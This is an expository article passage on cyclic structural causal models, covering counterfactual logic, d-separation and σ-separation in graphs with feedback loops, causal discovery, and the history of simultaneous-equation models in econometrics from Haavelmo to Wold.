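A set of counterfactual claims is *satisfiable* if all of them are true in some model. Halpern measures how hard it is to decide satisfiability using the class NP, which contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly when given suitable evidence. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

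When the list of variables and their values is part of the input, deciding whether some acyclic model satisfies a set of counterfactual claims is NP-complete. The problem is NP-hard because it includes propositional satisfiability as a special case, with each proposition represented by a variable that equals 1 when the proposition is true. It is in NP because a yes answer can be checked quickly using an ordering of the variables and one solution for each intervention that the claims mention, without writing out the equations, which could be far too long. The claims must hold in these solutions, and no variable may take different values in two solutions that agree on all earlier variables. If both conditions are met, suitable equations exist.

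This check does not work without an ordering of the variables. Halpern proves that satisfiability is NP-hard for simple and arbitrary models, and conjectures that it is NP-complete. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, prove NP-completeness for a related language, but their models also order the variables. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) covers languages that express probabilities of counterfactuals and can sum them over a variable's values. Satisfiability for these languages is NEXP-complete, so guessing and checking a model can take exponential time. Neither result answers Halpern's question about cyclic models, which still appears to be open.

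### Closest worlds

The best-known earlier logic of counterfactuals is the one the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. On this account, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. Worlds are ordered by their similarity to the actual one, and more similar worlds are closer. Robert Stalnaker's 1968 version assumes that there is always a single closest world.

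Galles and Pearl argued that acyclic causal models add no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's. Halpern confirmed a version of this claim in his 2011 paper. For every acyclic model, there is an ordering of worlds that makes the same counterfactuals true, and the closest world in that ordering is the model's solution after the intervention. The converse holds only for orderings that meet their own acyclicity condition.

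Lewis's logic does not include reversibility. Suppose three binary variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, are all actually 0. Let the closest other world be (1, 0, 0) and the next closest be (1, 1, 1). If X₁ and X₂ were 1, X₃ would be 1, and if X₁ and X₃ were 1, X₂ would be 1. Reversibility would then imply that if X₁ were 1, X₂ would be 1. But X₂ is 0 in the closest world where X₁ is 1, which is (1, 0, 0).

Conversely, some simple models with loops break Lewis's logic. Halpern's example has three variables with values 0 and 1:

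- X₁ = 1 if X₃ = 1 and X₂ = 0, and 0 otherwise
- X₂ = 1 if X₁ = 1 and X₃ = 0, and 0 otherwise
- X₃ = 1 if X₂ = 1 and X₁ = 0, and 0 otherwise

X₁, X₂ and X₃ are all 0 without intervention. Setting X₁ to 1 gives (1, 1, 0), setting X₂ to 1 gives (0, 1, 1), and setting X₃ to 1 gives (1, 0, 1). No ordering makes these the closest worlds in which X₁, X₂ and X₃, respectively, are 1. Suppose X₁ is 1 in the closest world where at least one variable is 1. That world is then also a closest world with X₁ = 1, so X₂ is 1 and X₃ is 0. But this makes it a closest world with X₂ = 1 as well, so X₃ must be 1, a contradiction. Starting from X₂ or X₃ leads to the same contradiction.

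This also exposes a gap in Galles and Pearl's argument, which would apply to simple models as well as acyclic ones. They set aside a Lewisian axiom about suppositions containing "or", because an intervention sets variables to particular values and cannot set "X₁ = 1 or X₂ = 1". The proof above needs such a supposition, that at least one variable is 1, even though its premises and conclusion contain none. Halpern shows that the remaining axioms do not rule out the example.

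### What reversibility forbids

Reversibility implies that two events cannot each depend counterfactually on the other. In Lewis's sense, one event depends counterfactually on another if both occur and the first would not have occurred without the second. Let W = 1 and Y = 1 mean that the two events occur, and 0 that they do not. If each depended on the other, setting W to 0 would make Y 0, and setting Y to 0 would make W 0. Reversibility would then imply that both are actually 0, which contradicts the assumption that both events occur.

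Lam (2012), in *Causal modeling, reversibility, and logics of counterfactuals*, reports this result from joint work with Zhang and De Clercq, and notes that Pearl's logic still permits cycles of dependence among three or more events. In the last example, X₂ = 0 depends on X₁ = 0, X₃ = 0 depends on X₂ = 0, and X₁ = 0 depends on X₃ = 0. Lam finds this peculiar, since a cycle of three seems no more metaphysically acceptable than a cycle of two.

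Adding a suitable form of reversibility to Stalnaker's logic rules out cycles of every length. Suppose setting X₁ to 1 would make X₂ equal to 1, setting X₂ to 1 would make X₃ equal to 1, and setting X₃ to 1 would make X₁ equal to 1. Then the closest world where X₂ = 1 is at least as close as the closest world where X₁ = 1. The same reasoning applies to each step of the cycle, so all three closest worlds must be the same world. Each variable is 1 in that world, so any two of the events depend on each other, which reversibility rules out.

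Fang and Zhang (2023), in *A Characterization of Lewisian Causal Models*, prove that the causal models matching Stalnaker's account are exactly the simple ones without a cycle of counterfactual dependence. A loop in the graph does not always create such a cycle. For example, Halpern's loop of three variables, each taking the value 0, 1 or 2, fits Stalnaker's account. If worlds with fewer variables equal to 1 count as closer, and ties go to the world with fewer violated equations, then the closest world for each intervention is its solution. For X₁ = 1, this is the world with X₀ = 2 and X₂ = 0, where only the equation for X₁ fails.

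The model X = Y, Y = −X does not fit closest-world semantics. Setting X to 1 gives Y = −1, setting Y to −1 gives X = −1, setting X to −1 gives Y = 1, and setting Y to 1 gives X = 1. The closest worlds for these four interventions would all have to be the same world, which is impossible because X cannot be both 1 and −1.

Fang and Zhang also characterise the models that match Lewis's more permissive account, where several worlds can tie for closest. Such a model has exactly one solution without intervention and at least one after every intervention. Setting a variable to a value it takes in some solution must not create new solutions, either in the original model or after another intervention. This excludes A = B, B = min(A, W), W = 1 − A. Finally, if interventions form a ring in which each has a solution where the next one's settings hold, each must also have a solution where the previous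 one's settings hold. Halpern's example above violates this last condition because setting X₃ to 1 makes X₁ equal to 1, but setting X₁ to 1 leaves X₃ at 0.

It is unclear how much these failures matter in practice. Halpern doubts that simple models with loops are good models of causality, and knows of no interesting real situation that one captures. The row of masses and springs is such a situation, if positions can take infinitely many values. It also fits Lewis's account. With two masses at q₁ and q₂ between walls at 0 and L, we can rank positions by q₁² + (q₂ − q₁)² + (L − q₂)², which orders them by the energy stored in the springs. If we hold either mass in place, the other comes to rest where this sum is smallest.

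Halpern also suspects that the cyclic models that arise in practice will fit Lewis's framework. The springs support this, but X = Y, Y = −X could describe an ordinary situation with two people, where the first copies the second and the second does the opposite of the first.

### Infinitely many variables and restricted interventions

The axioms above assume finitely many variables, but some models need infinitely many, for example one for the temperature at every moment of an hour. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2022) handles such systems with *generalized structural-equations models*. These models need not contain equations, because they directly assign a set of possible outcomes to each combination of exogenous values and intervention. They also specify which interventions are allowed, in the sense of being feasible or meaningful, and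 the language can express only counterfactuals about those.

When a variable has infinitely many possible values, the axiom that it takes one of them would require an infinitely long formula. Halpern and Peters replace this axiom with a rule of inference and obtain a sound and complete system for generalized models of any size.

When there are finitely many variables and values and every intervention is allowed, the generalized models that satisfy Halpern's axioms for arbitrary models match the ordinary ones exactly. This no longer holds if some interventions are not allowed. Suppose X and Y take the values 0 and 1, and we may only observe them. A generalized model can have both (0, 0) and (0, 1) as outcomes for (X, Y). No ordinary model can, because its equation for Y would have to give two values for X = 0.

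If do(X = 0) were allowed, the axioms would rule this out, because fixing every variable except Y must leave exactly one outcome. Without it, the language cannot express the conflict, and all the axioms hold. Halpern's axioms are therefore incomplete for ordinary models under restricted interventions. The equations guarantee some facts about the allowed interventions that can be proved only by reasoning about interventions that are not allowed.

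## Which independencies does a graph with directed cycles imply?

Researchers who cannot experiment on a system can still check which variables are independent in passively collected data. Two variables are *independent* if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are *conditionally independent* given a third variable if this holds once we know the third. The graph of an acyclic SCM implies some of these independencies whatever the equations are, and a rule called *d-separation* finds all of them. In a graph with directed cycles, d-separation can give wrong answers, even if the model has exactly one solution under every perfect intervention.

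### d-separation in acyclic graphs

In the gas grill model, suppose the connection and the knob vary randomly and independently. Both have arrows into Gas level, so Gas level is a *collider*, a variable where two arrows on a path meet head to head. If we learn that the gas level is 0 and the knob is at 3, we can infer that the gas is disconnected. Conditioning on a collider, or on something it affects, can therefore make its causes dependent.

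Conditioning on any other variable on a path has the opposite effect. On the path Gas level → Flame → Meat cooked, knowing the gas level helps us predict whether the meat is cooked, but it doesn't help further once we know the flame.

The general rule covers paths whose arrows point in any direction. A set of variables C blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The path contains a collider that is neither in C nor an ancestor of anything in C.
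- The path contains a non-collider that is in C.

Two variables are *d-separated* given C if C blocks every path between them. In an acyclic SCM, they are then independent given C. If one exogenous variable enters the equations of two endogenous variables, we join those two variables with a two-headed arrow.

### A loop where d-separation fails

Consider a model with four independent exogenous variables:

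x₁ = e₁

x₂ = e₂

x₃ = a(x₁)x₄ + e₃

x₄ = b(x₂)x₃ + e₄

Here a and b are functions whose product always lies strictly between −1 and 1. For any values of x₁ and x₂, the last two equations form a linear system with ab ≠ 1, so the model is simple.

The graph has arrows x₁ → x₃ and x₂ → x₄, and x₃ and x₄ have arrows to each other. Two paths connect x₁ and x₂: x₁ → x₃ → x₄ ← x₂ and x₁ → x₃ ← x₄ ← x₂. The only non-collider is x₃ on the first path and x₄ on the second, so conditioning on both variables blocks both paths. By d-separation, x₁ and x₂ should be independent given x₃ and x₄.

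To test this, write pᵢ for the probability density of eᵢ. The joint density of the four variables is

p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · p₃(x₃ − a(x₁)x₄) · p₄(x₄ − b(x₂)x₃) · |1 − a(x₁)b(x₂)|.

The last factor appears because the loop rescales the noise. A small region of values for (e₃, e₄) becomes a region of values for (x₃, x₄) that is 1/|1 − ab| times as large, so the density is multiplied by |1 − ab|.

With x₃ and x₄ fixed, x₁ and x₂ are independent only if this expression splits into a part containing x₁ and a part containing x₂. None of the first four factors contains both variables, so only the last factor could prevent this. The last factor splits only if (1 − ab)(1 − a′b′) equals (1 − ab′)(1 − a′b) for any two values a and a′ of the first function and b and b′ of the second. This reduces to (a − a′)(b − b′) = 0, so at least one of the functions must be constant.

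For example, let x₁ and x₂ be fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and let a = 0.9x₁ and b = 0.9x₂. Suppose we observe x₃ = x₄ = 0. Then e₃ and e₄ are both 0 whatever the coins show, so only the last factor distinguishes the four combinations. It is 0.19 if both coins are 1, and 1 otherwise. The probability that x₁ = 1 is therefore one half if x₂ = 0, but 0.19/1.19, or about 16%, if x₂ = 1. When both coins are 1, the loop amplifies the noise and spreads x₃ and x₄ over a wider range, which makes values near zero rarer.

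*Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models* (Spirtes, 1995) gives the original counterexample, which multiplies the variables directly. This amounts to setting a = x₁ and b = x₂, with normally distributed noise. The printed density contains 1/|1 − x₁x₂| instead of |1 − x₁x₂|, but the conclusion still holds because neither expression factors into a function of x₁ times a function of x₂.

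Bongers and colleagues use these equations as an example of a simple cyclic model, but the model doesn't meet their definition of simple because an intervention can leave it without a solution. After do(x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1), the remaining equations are x₃ = x₄ + e₃ and x₄ = x₃ + e₄, which almost surely have no solution. Without intervention, x₁x₂ = 1 has probability zero, so the model still has a unique distribution and violates d-separation. Keeping |ab| below 1 rules out the case with no solution and shows that d-separation can also fail in a simple model.

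### Why linear models are safe

If a and b are constants, x₁ and x₂ have to enter the loop in another way, for example through x₃ = x₁ + ax₄ + e₃ and x₄ = x₂ + bx₃ + e₄. The extra factor |1 − ab| is then constant, so it no longer creates a dependence between x₁ and x₂. Spirtes proved that d-separation implies conditional independence in linear models with independent noise, with or without loops. Bongers and colleagues give a version that also allows shared noise. It requires the model to have a unique solution, every equation to contain some noise, and the exogenous variables to have a joint density.

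In an acyclic model with independent noise, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. This simpler rule fails even in the linear loop. The parents of x₄ are x₂ and x₃, and x₁ is not a descendant of x₄. But x₃ is a collider between x₁ and x₄, so x₁ still carries information about x₄ given both parents. If a is positive, a high x₁ makes a low x₄ more likely for a given x₃.

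### Discrete variables and the Pearl–Dechter error

When the variables are discrete, we work with the probabilities of individual values, so we don't have to account for how the loop stretches a region. Suppose the equations have exactly one solution for every setting of the exogenous variables, and each equation has its own independent noise term eᵢ. The variables then take the values x exactly when each eᵢ satisfies its equation at x. These events are independent, so the probability of x is a product with one term per variable. In the four-variable graph, this product always makes x₁ and x₂ independent given x₃ and x₄.

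*Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (Pearl and Dechter, 1996) illustrates this with a loop in which x₃ and x₄ range from 1 to 4. A switch for each equation selects one of two functions. The switch for x₃ is on if x₁ or a noise bit is 1, and the switch for x₄ works the same way with x₂ and another noise bit. The four combinations of switches give four different solutions: (4, 4), (4, 3), (3, 4) and (2, 2). Observing x₃ and x₄ therefore reveals both switches, and x₁ then gives no further information about x₂.

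Pearl and Dechter claimed that d-separation holds in every discrete model with a unique solution and independent noise. To cover d-separation among only some of the variables, their proof deletes the equations of all variables that are not ancestors of the ones in question. They argued that the deleted equations impose no constraint because each can be satisfied whatever its inputs are, but several equations cannot always be satisfied together.

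Neal (2000), in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, gave a counterexample with seven binary variables. Without one that Neal says is dispensable, it amounts to this:

- A and B are fair coin flips with values 0 and 1
- C = D
- D = C
- F = 1 − G if A + B + C is odd, and F = 0 otherwise
- G = F

The equations for F and G contradict each other if A + B + C is odd, so the sum must be even. C is therefore 1 when coins A and B differ and 0 when they agree, and the equations have exactly one solution for each result of the two flips. F and G are not ancestors of A, B or C, and deleting them leaves no path between A and B, so A and B are d-separated given C. But A and B are still dependent given C, because once we know C, either coin determines the other.

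The equations for C and D alone allow two solutions, and the equations for F and G determine which one holds. In the same way, an intervention on one variable can affect another even when no path leads from the first to the second.

According to Neal, Pearl suggested fixing this by requiring that some order of updating the variables reaches the solution from any starting values. Information then flows only along the arrows, so a variable's non-ancestors cannot affect it. The counterexample does not meet this requirement because F and G can flip back and forth forever.

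Bongers and colleagues use a condition called *ancestral unique solvability*, which requires a unique solution for every set of variables that contains all its own ancestors. The condition does not refer to updating. In the counterexample, C and D form such a set and have two solutions. In a discrete model that meets the condition, we can calculate the probabilities for such a set from its own equations alone, and d-separation is valid. Bongers and colleagues show that a linear model with a unique solution also has a unique solution for each of these sets, so we don't need to check them separately.

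### Solving each loop as a unit

Nonlinear models with continuous variables need a weaker criterion. We can derive it by removing the loops from the model without changing its distribution.

A *strongly connected component* is a largest set of variables each of which can be reached from every other along the arrows. In the four-variable model, x₃ and x₄ form one component, and x₁ and x₂ are each a component on their own. If the model is uniquely solvable with respect to every component, we can replace each component's equations with their solution. For x₃ and x₄, this gives

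x₃ = (e₃ + a(x₁)e₄) / (1 − a(x₁)b(x₂))

x₄ = (e₄ + b(x₂)e₃) / (1 − a(x₁)b(x₂)).

The resulting acyclic model, called an *acyclification*, has the same distribution. Both x₁ and x₂ now have arrows into x₃, which makes x₃ a collider between them. Conditioning on x₃ opens the path between x₁ and x₂, so d-separation in the new graph no longer implies the false independence.

The acyclification does not reproduce the effects of interventions. In the original model, do(x₃ = 1) makes x₄ equal to b(x₂) + e₄. In the acyclification, the same intervention leaves x₄ unchanged, because the solution for x₄ no longer contains x₃.

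We can also build the new graph without knowing the equations:

1. Find the strongly connected components.
2. Delete the arrows inside each component.
3. If an outside variable had an arrow to one member of a component, draw an arrow from it to every member.
4. Join the members of each component to one another with two-headed arrows, since they now share noise. If members of two different components shared noise, join every member of one to every member of the other as well.

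Spirtes had already proposed a similar *collapsed graph*, in which the members of a component are numbered and an arrow runs from each lower-numbered member to each higher-numbered one. For models with densities, Spirtes proved that d-separation in the collapsed graph implies conditional independence, and conjectured that this criterion identifies every independence implied by the original graph.

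Forré and Mooij later defined *σ-separation*, which gives the same separations directly from the original graph. It keeps the rule for colliders, but a non-collider in C blocks a path only if, on that path, it has an arrow to a neighbour in a different component. Two variables outside C are σ-separated given C if C blocks every path between them under these rules.

On the path x₁ → x₃ → x₄ ← x₂, for example, x₃ is a non-collider, but its arrow leads to x₄ in the same component, so conditioning on x₃ does not block the path. Conditioning on x₄ opens the path because x₄ is a collider. So x₁ and x₂ are not σ-separated given x₃ and x₄. Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles*, explain the rule by saying that the dependence inside a loop is so strong that conditioning can interrupt it only where an arrow leaves the loop.

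σ-separation still yields useful independencies. Add a variable x₅ = x₃ + e₅, which the loop affects but which does not affect the loop. The arrow from x₃ to x₅ leaves the component, so conditioning on x₃ separates x₅ from x₁, x₂ and x₄. And if we condition on nothing, x₁ and x₂ are σ-separated. Any variables that are σ-separated are also d-separated, and in an acyclic graph, where every component has one member, the two criteria agree.

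Bongers and colleagues state that σ-separation implies conditional independence if the model is uniquely solvable with respect to each strongly connected component. Having a solution for each component is not enough. For example, any pair of random variables solves the model x₁ = x₁, x₂ = x₂, including two that are always equal, so x₁ and x₂ can be dependent even though no arrow joins them.

An intervention can split a component into smaller ones that are not uniquely solvable. Simple models do not have this problem, so σ-separation remains valid for them after every perfect intervention, as long as we remove the arrows into the fixed variables. σ-separation also holds for counterfactuals in the graph of the twin model.

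### Models with several solutions

If a model has several solutions, its equations do not determine how often each occurs, so they do not determine the independencies either. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, use their own rule to set the probabilities and introduce a corresponding graph-separation criterion, *p-separation*. Their theory covers every model whose variables have finitely many values, except those with no solution at all.

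Ferradini and colleagues derive the criterion by cutting arrows until no loop remains. If we cut the arrow from x₄ to x₃, for example, x₃ takes its input from a stand-in that is equally likely to have any possible value of x₄. We then keep only the cases in which the stand-in matches x₄, and the original equations hold in those cases. Selecting cases by their outcome is called *post-selection*. The researchers borrowed the construction from quantum teleportation, a protocol for transferring a quantum state.

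The p-separation criterion is provably sound and complete. Soundness means that p-separated variables are conditionally independent in every model the theory covers. Completeness means that if variables are not p-separated, they are conditionally dependent in some covered model with the same graph. So no criterion based on the graph alone could identify more independencies that hold in all these models.

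On the four-variable graph, p-separation and σ-separation each imply an independence that the other does not. In any finite-valued model on this graph, the probabilities are proportional to a product with one term per variable, so x₁ and x₂ are independent given x₃ and x₄. Because p-separation is complete, it includes this independence. σ-separation omits it because the independence can fail for continuous variables.

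Without conditioning, x₁ and x₂ are σ-separated but not p-separated. Suppose all four variables are 0 or 1, and x₁ and x₂ are fair coin flips. Let x₃ copy x₄ if x₁ = 0 and take the opposite value if x₁ = 1, and let x₄ copy or reverse x₃ in the same way, depending on x₂. The loop has two solutions if the coins agree and none if they differ. Post-selection discards the cases without a solution, so the coins always agree in the cases that remain. The theorem about σ-separation does not cover this example because it requires the loop to have a unique solution.

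### Learning a graph from data

*Causal discovery* means inferring a causal graph from data. One family of methods tests which variables are conditionally independent and looks for graphs that explain the results. These methods usually also assume *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data corresponds to a separation in the graph.

Faithfulness can fail when terms cancel. The equations x₁ = x₂ − e and x₂ = 0.5x₁ + e have the single solution x₁ = 0, x₂ = e. Since x₁ never varies, the two variables are independent even though each appears in the other's equation. In linear acyclic models with normal noise, such cancellations occur only for exceptional coefficients. Bongers and colleagues knew of no comparable result for models with cycles.

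Forré and Mooij's 2018 paper presents the first causal discovery algorithm that allows nonlinear equations, cycles and hidden common causes together. The algorithm weights the results of independence tests and searches for the graph that fits them best under σ-separation. It can combine observational and experimental data, but it was tested only on simulated data.

Some older algorithms need no modification for cyclic models. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) studies discovery under σ-separation. Garcez Vicente and colleagues credit it with showing that Fast Causal Inference, which was designed for acyclic graphs with hidden common causes, also works for simple cyclic models. *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) also builds on σ-separation.

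A cyclic graph and its acyclification have the same separations, so if we assume only σ-separation and faithfulness, we cannot detect a loop from independence tests on passive data. We can detect one by experiment, for instance if fixing x₃ changes x₄ and fixing x₄ changes x₃.

In linear models, d-separation yields more independencies, which can reveal a loop without an experiment. In the linear version of the four-variable graph, x₁ and x₂ are independent both unconditionally and given x₃ and x₄, and any other independency the graph implies follows from these two. According to Spirtes, no acyclic graph matches this pattern, even with additional variables. The pattern does not determine the graph, because it would be the same if x₁ fed into x₄ and x₂ into x₃.

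### Predicting the effects of interventions

Pearl's *do-calculus* is a set of three rules for deriving the effects of interventions from other probabilities, including those in passively observed data. The rules give conditions for ignoring an observation, replacing an intervention with an observation, or dropping an intervention. Forré and Mooij's *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) extends the calculus to cyclic models by stating these conditions in terms of σ-separation.

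To see when observing x₃ can replace intervening on it, we can add a variable I that represents the decision to intervene and has an arrow into x₃. If y is σ-separated from I given x₃, then observing x₃ = 1 and setting x₃ to 1 give the same probabilities for y. This holds for x₅, because the arrow from x₃ to x₅ leaves the loop. It does not hold for x₄, because the path I → x₃ → x₄ stays open. Observing and setting also differed in the loop of x and y, where the regression slope was 0.8 but the effect of setting x was 0.5.

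Earlier work had justified a method that selects background variables through independence tests, but only for acyclic models. Garcez Vicente and colleagues prove that the method works unchanged in simple models with cycles. Their proof replaces the graph with its acyclifications, applies the acyclic theorem and transfers the result back. They assume σ-faithfulness, and that neither the treatment nor the outcome affects the background variables. The background variables can therefore form a cycle, but the treatment cannot be part of one.

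*Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Boeken and Mooij, 2026) extends these results to systems that change continuously under random disturbances. Each variable in its graphs stands for a quantity's whole history, and a perfect intervention fixes all of that history. The running example is the repressilator, a ring of three genes in which each gene's protein inhibits the next gene. Switching off the gene lacI stops the inhibition of tetR, whose protein then suppresses cI.

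For systems with suitable solvability properties, σ-separation provably implies conditional independence between histories, and the do-calculus holds. If the random disturbances are simply added to each variable's rate of change, the stronger d-separation criterion also holds, even when the graph has directed cycles. An approximation in small time steps suggests why, because each step depends only on earlier values. The joint density is then a product with one term per variable's history, and it has no counterpart to the factor |1 − ab|.

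Existing discovery algorithms therefore apply to such systems, provided researchers can test for independence between whole histories. Boeken and Mooij assume a perfect test in their demonstration. They also warn that independencies between continuous histories may no longer hold when researchers measure the system only at intervals.

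## Can simultaneous equations in economics be read causally?

Economists have asked what interventions do to loops since the 1940s, because their standard model of a market contains one. Take a good with price P and yearly quantity Q:

Demand: Q = 100 − 2P + u

Supply: Q = 10 + P + v

The shocks u and v stand for everything else that affects buyers and sellers. They are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. Economists call such a system *simultaneous* or *interdependent*, because both equations must hold at once. Solving the equations gives P = 30 + (u − v)/3 and Q = 40 + (u + 2v)/3, so without shocks the price is 30 and the quantity is 40.

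Suppose an economist has many years of data from this market and wants to know how buyers respond to price. Regressing Q on P gives a slope of −0.5, but the demand curve has slope −2 and the supply curve has slope 1. More data would not help because, as in the loop of x and y, the demand equation's noise is correlated with its input. A high u also raises the price, so buyers look less sensitive to price than they are, an error called *simultaneity bias*. The regression would give −2 if only supply shifted, since the data would then lie along the demand curve, and 1 if only demand shifted. Here both shift equally, so the result is halfway between.

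### The experiment behind an equation

In 1943, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained what a coefficient such as −2 means if it is not a regression slope. According to *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014), he took the two equations y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂ and showed that ax is not the expected value of y for someone who observes x. Instead, he interpreted a in terms of government planning, as the amount y changes per unit of x if the government controls x. In the market, a forecaster who sees a price of 20 should expect a quantity of 45, but a government that sets the price at 20 should expect buyers to want 60.

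Haavelmo also gave a procedure for calculating the effects of such a policy. In the 1943 example, a government adjusts its spending to keep national income at a chosen level. The equations for consumption and private investment stay the same, but the equation that adds up income gains a term for government spending. We can treat the market the same way by changing the condition demand = supply to demand = supply + g, where g is the amount the government sells from its own stores. To hold the price at 20, the government must sell 60 − 30 = 30 units.

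*Structural Models and Econometrics* (Haavelmo, 2015), written for a 1954 meeting in Uppsala but unpublished for sixty years, ties every structural relation to an experiment that someone could conceivably carry out. For a demand curve, the experimenter fixes one price after another, holds income and other prices constant, and records how much buyers take. A working market is a different experiment because nobody fixes the price. Market data can still be informative about the demand curve, but the economist must model how they arose.

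The distinction was still causing disputes in 1992, when the economist Arthur Goldberger described ax as the expected value of y if x were fixed, and the statistician Nanny Wermuth objected that ax is not the expected value of y given x. Both quoted Haavelmo. Pearl considers both correct, because a describes an experiment, not any property of the joint distribution of x and y. Their disagreement was about what the coefficient means, so a better estimator could not have settled it.

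Finding the coefficient is a separate problem. Koopmans (1949) divides it into two steps: inferring the joint distribution from the observations, and inferring the structural equations from that distribution. The second step is the *identification problem*, and more data do not solve it. If the shocks are normal, two means, two variances and a covariance describe the distribution of P and Q. The equations contain six unknowns, because each curve has an intercept, a slope and a shock variance. Other pairs of curves therefore fit these five numbers equally well, such as Q = 82 − 1.4P for demand and Q = −20 + 2P for supply, with suitable shock variances. These curves also cross at a price of 30 and a quantity of 40, but at a price of 20 buyers would want 54 units instead of 60.

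### Which variable does each equation determine?

Both market equations have Q on the left, so to write the market as an SCM with two variables, we must solve one of them for P. We solve the supply equation if sellers quote a price for whatever quantity buyers order, and the demand equation if buyers bid a price for whatever quantity sellers bring. The table gives the results without shocks.

| Model | Equation for Q | Equation for P | No intervention | do(P = 20) | do(Q = 50) |
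|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers set the price | Q = 100 − 2P + u | P = Q − 10 − v | P = 30, Q = 40 | Q = 60 | P = 40 |
| Buyers set the price | Q = 10 + P + v | P = 50 − 0.5Q + 0.5u | P = 30, Q = 40 | Q = 30 | P = 25 |

Both models are simple, and they have the same solution for all values of the shocks, so no data from the undisturbed market can distinguish them. But do(P = 20) deletes the supply equation from one model and the demand equation from the other. If the supply equation is deleted, buyers order 60 units and sellers must deliver them, whereas if the demand equation is deleted, sellers bring 30 units and buyers must take them.

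The choice of which variable an equation determines is called *normalisation*. Fisher (1969), in *Causation and Specification in Economic Theory and Econometrics*, argues that it follows from whose behaviour the equation describes. Imagine that the government suppresses all the equations but one and fixes all the variables but one. The remaining equation then determines the remaining variable, as the investment equation determines investment. Supply and demand look like an exception only because the model leaves something out. Quantity demanded and quantity supplied are different variables, each with its own equation:

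D = 100 − 2P + u

S = 10 + P + v

A third equation must then describe how the price makes D and S equal. The market model of Bongers and colleagues has this form, with P = P + (D − S) as the third equation. The intervention do(P = 20) deletes the price equation and leaves the equations for D and S unchanged. Without shocks, D is then 60 and S is 30, a shortage of 30. The two-variable models cannot represent a shortage because they use a single variable for both quantities.

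How much people buy depends on how the government enforces the price. If it only forbids higher prices and cannot force anyone to sell, people buy 30 units. If it also sells another 30 from its stores, as in Haavelmo's procedure, they buy 60. If it sets a minimum price of 40, buyers want 20 units and sellers offer 50, so people buy 20. The model in which buyers set the price would give the right quantity, 30, when the government only forbids higher prices, but it would give 50 instead of 20 under the minimum price.

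In 1953, Herbert Simon proposed a *causal ordering* that does not require normalising the equations. We find the smallest groups of equations that determine their own variables, solve them, substitute the results into the remaining equations, and repeat. Suppose the model also includes rainfall, which affects supply, and sellers' revenue, which is PQ. Rainfall comes first, then price and quantity together, then revenue. If we do normalise the equations, Simon's groups are the strongly connected components of the graph. The ordering makes rainfall causally prior to price, but it puts price and quantity in the same group however we normalise, so we cannot use it to determine whether a price of 20 would lead to a quantity of 60 or 30.

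### Wold's causal chains

The Swedish statistician Herman Wold had long doubted that simultaneous equations could be read causally. He wanted economists to use *causal chains*, acyclic models whose equations give the expected response to earlier variables. He organised the 1954 Uppsala meeting and proposed the choice between the two kinds of system as its main theme. Afterwards, he complained that Haavelmo had not explained the rationale for "mixing causal relations with identities or equilibrium relations". The complaint has some merit, because the condition D = S does not describe anyone's decision, and do(P = 20) was ambiguous because the model lacked an account of how prices form.

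Another of Wold's objections concerned moving variables from one side of an equation to the other. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he contrasts the reversible equations of interdependent systems with regressions, which are irreversible. In the market, regressing Q on P gives a slope of −0.5. Regressing P on Q gives −0.2, and solving that equation for Q would give a slope of −5 rather than −0.5.

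In the same work, Wold attributes the difference between causal chains and interdependent systems to their random terms, and finds no such difference in systems without disturbances. This is right about prediction but not about interventions. Even when u and v are both zero, the two models in the table give different results if the price is set to 20.

In his appendix to the Uppsala paper, Haavelmo replies with a causal chain in which ordinary regression fails. Sellers set today's price in response to yesterday's price, a news report (about a threat of war, for example) and other random influences. Buyers then respond to today's price and the same news. Quantity does not affect price, but the news makes the random term in the demand equation statistically dependent on the price.

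Suppose the true slope of demand is −2, the news moves the price and the quantity demanded by equal amounts, and the other influences on the sellers vary as much as the news does. Among days with the same previous price, the regression slope is −1.5. The economist can still recover −2 by dividing the covariance of today's quantity with yesterday's price by the covariance of today's price with yesterday's price. This works because today's news is independent of yesterday's price, but as Haavelmo notes, yesterday's price must also influence today's.

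So removing the loop does not guarantee a correct regression. What matters for estimation is whether an equation's random term is independent of its inputs. A causal chain can even fit the data perfectly and still predict the wrong effects. If the market's shocks are normal, the chain

P = 30 + e₁

Q = 55 − 0.5P + e₂

with independent, suitably scaled noise terms, has exactly the same joint distribution of price and quantity as the market. Regression estimates this chain without bias, but the chain predicts a quantity of 45 after do(P = 20). In the market, buyers would want 60 units and sellers would offer 30.

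Wold (1960), in *A Generalization of Causal Chain Models*, compares the two kinds of system using conditional expectations. Wold later proposed that the variables on the right-hand side of an equation should be the model's predictions, so that buyers respond to the predicted price rather than the actual one. This restores a one-way causal reading. It also led Wold to a new estimator, which chooses parameters so that inserting the predictions into each equation returns the same predictions. Fisher replies that an estimator's value depends on its statistical properties, not its causal interpretation, and reports that most econometricians rejected Wold's interpretation.

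### Does interdependence come from coarse time periods?

The 1960 synthesis by Wold and Strotz treats an interdependent system as an approximation to a causal chain or as the chain's equilibrium. It also introduced a new way to represent interventions. Haavelmo had held a variable constant by adding an adjustable term to an equation, whereas Wold and Strotz deleted the variable's equation. Pearl traces the do-operator to this deletion. Robert Basmann defended the causal interpretation of interdependent systems in a critique, and Wold and Strotz replied in the same journal issue with *The Causal Interpretability of Structural Parameters* (1963).

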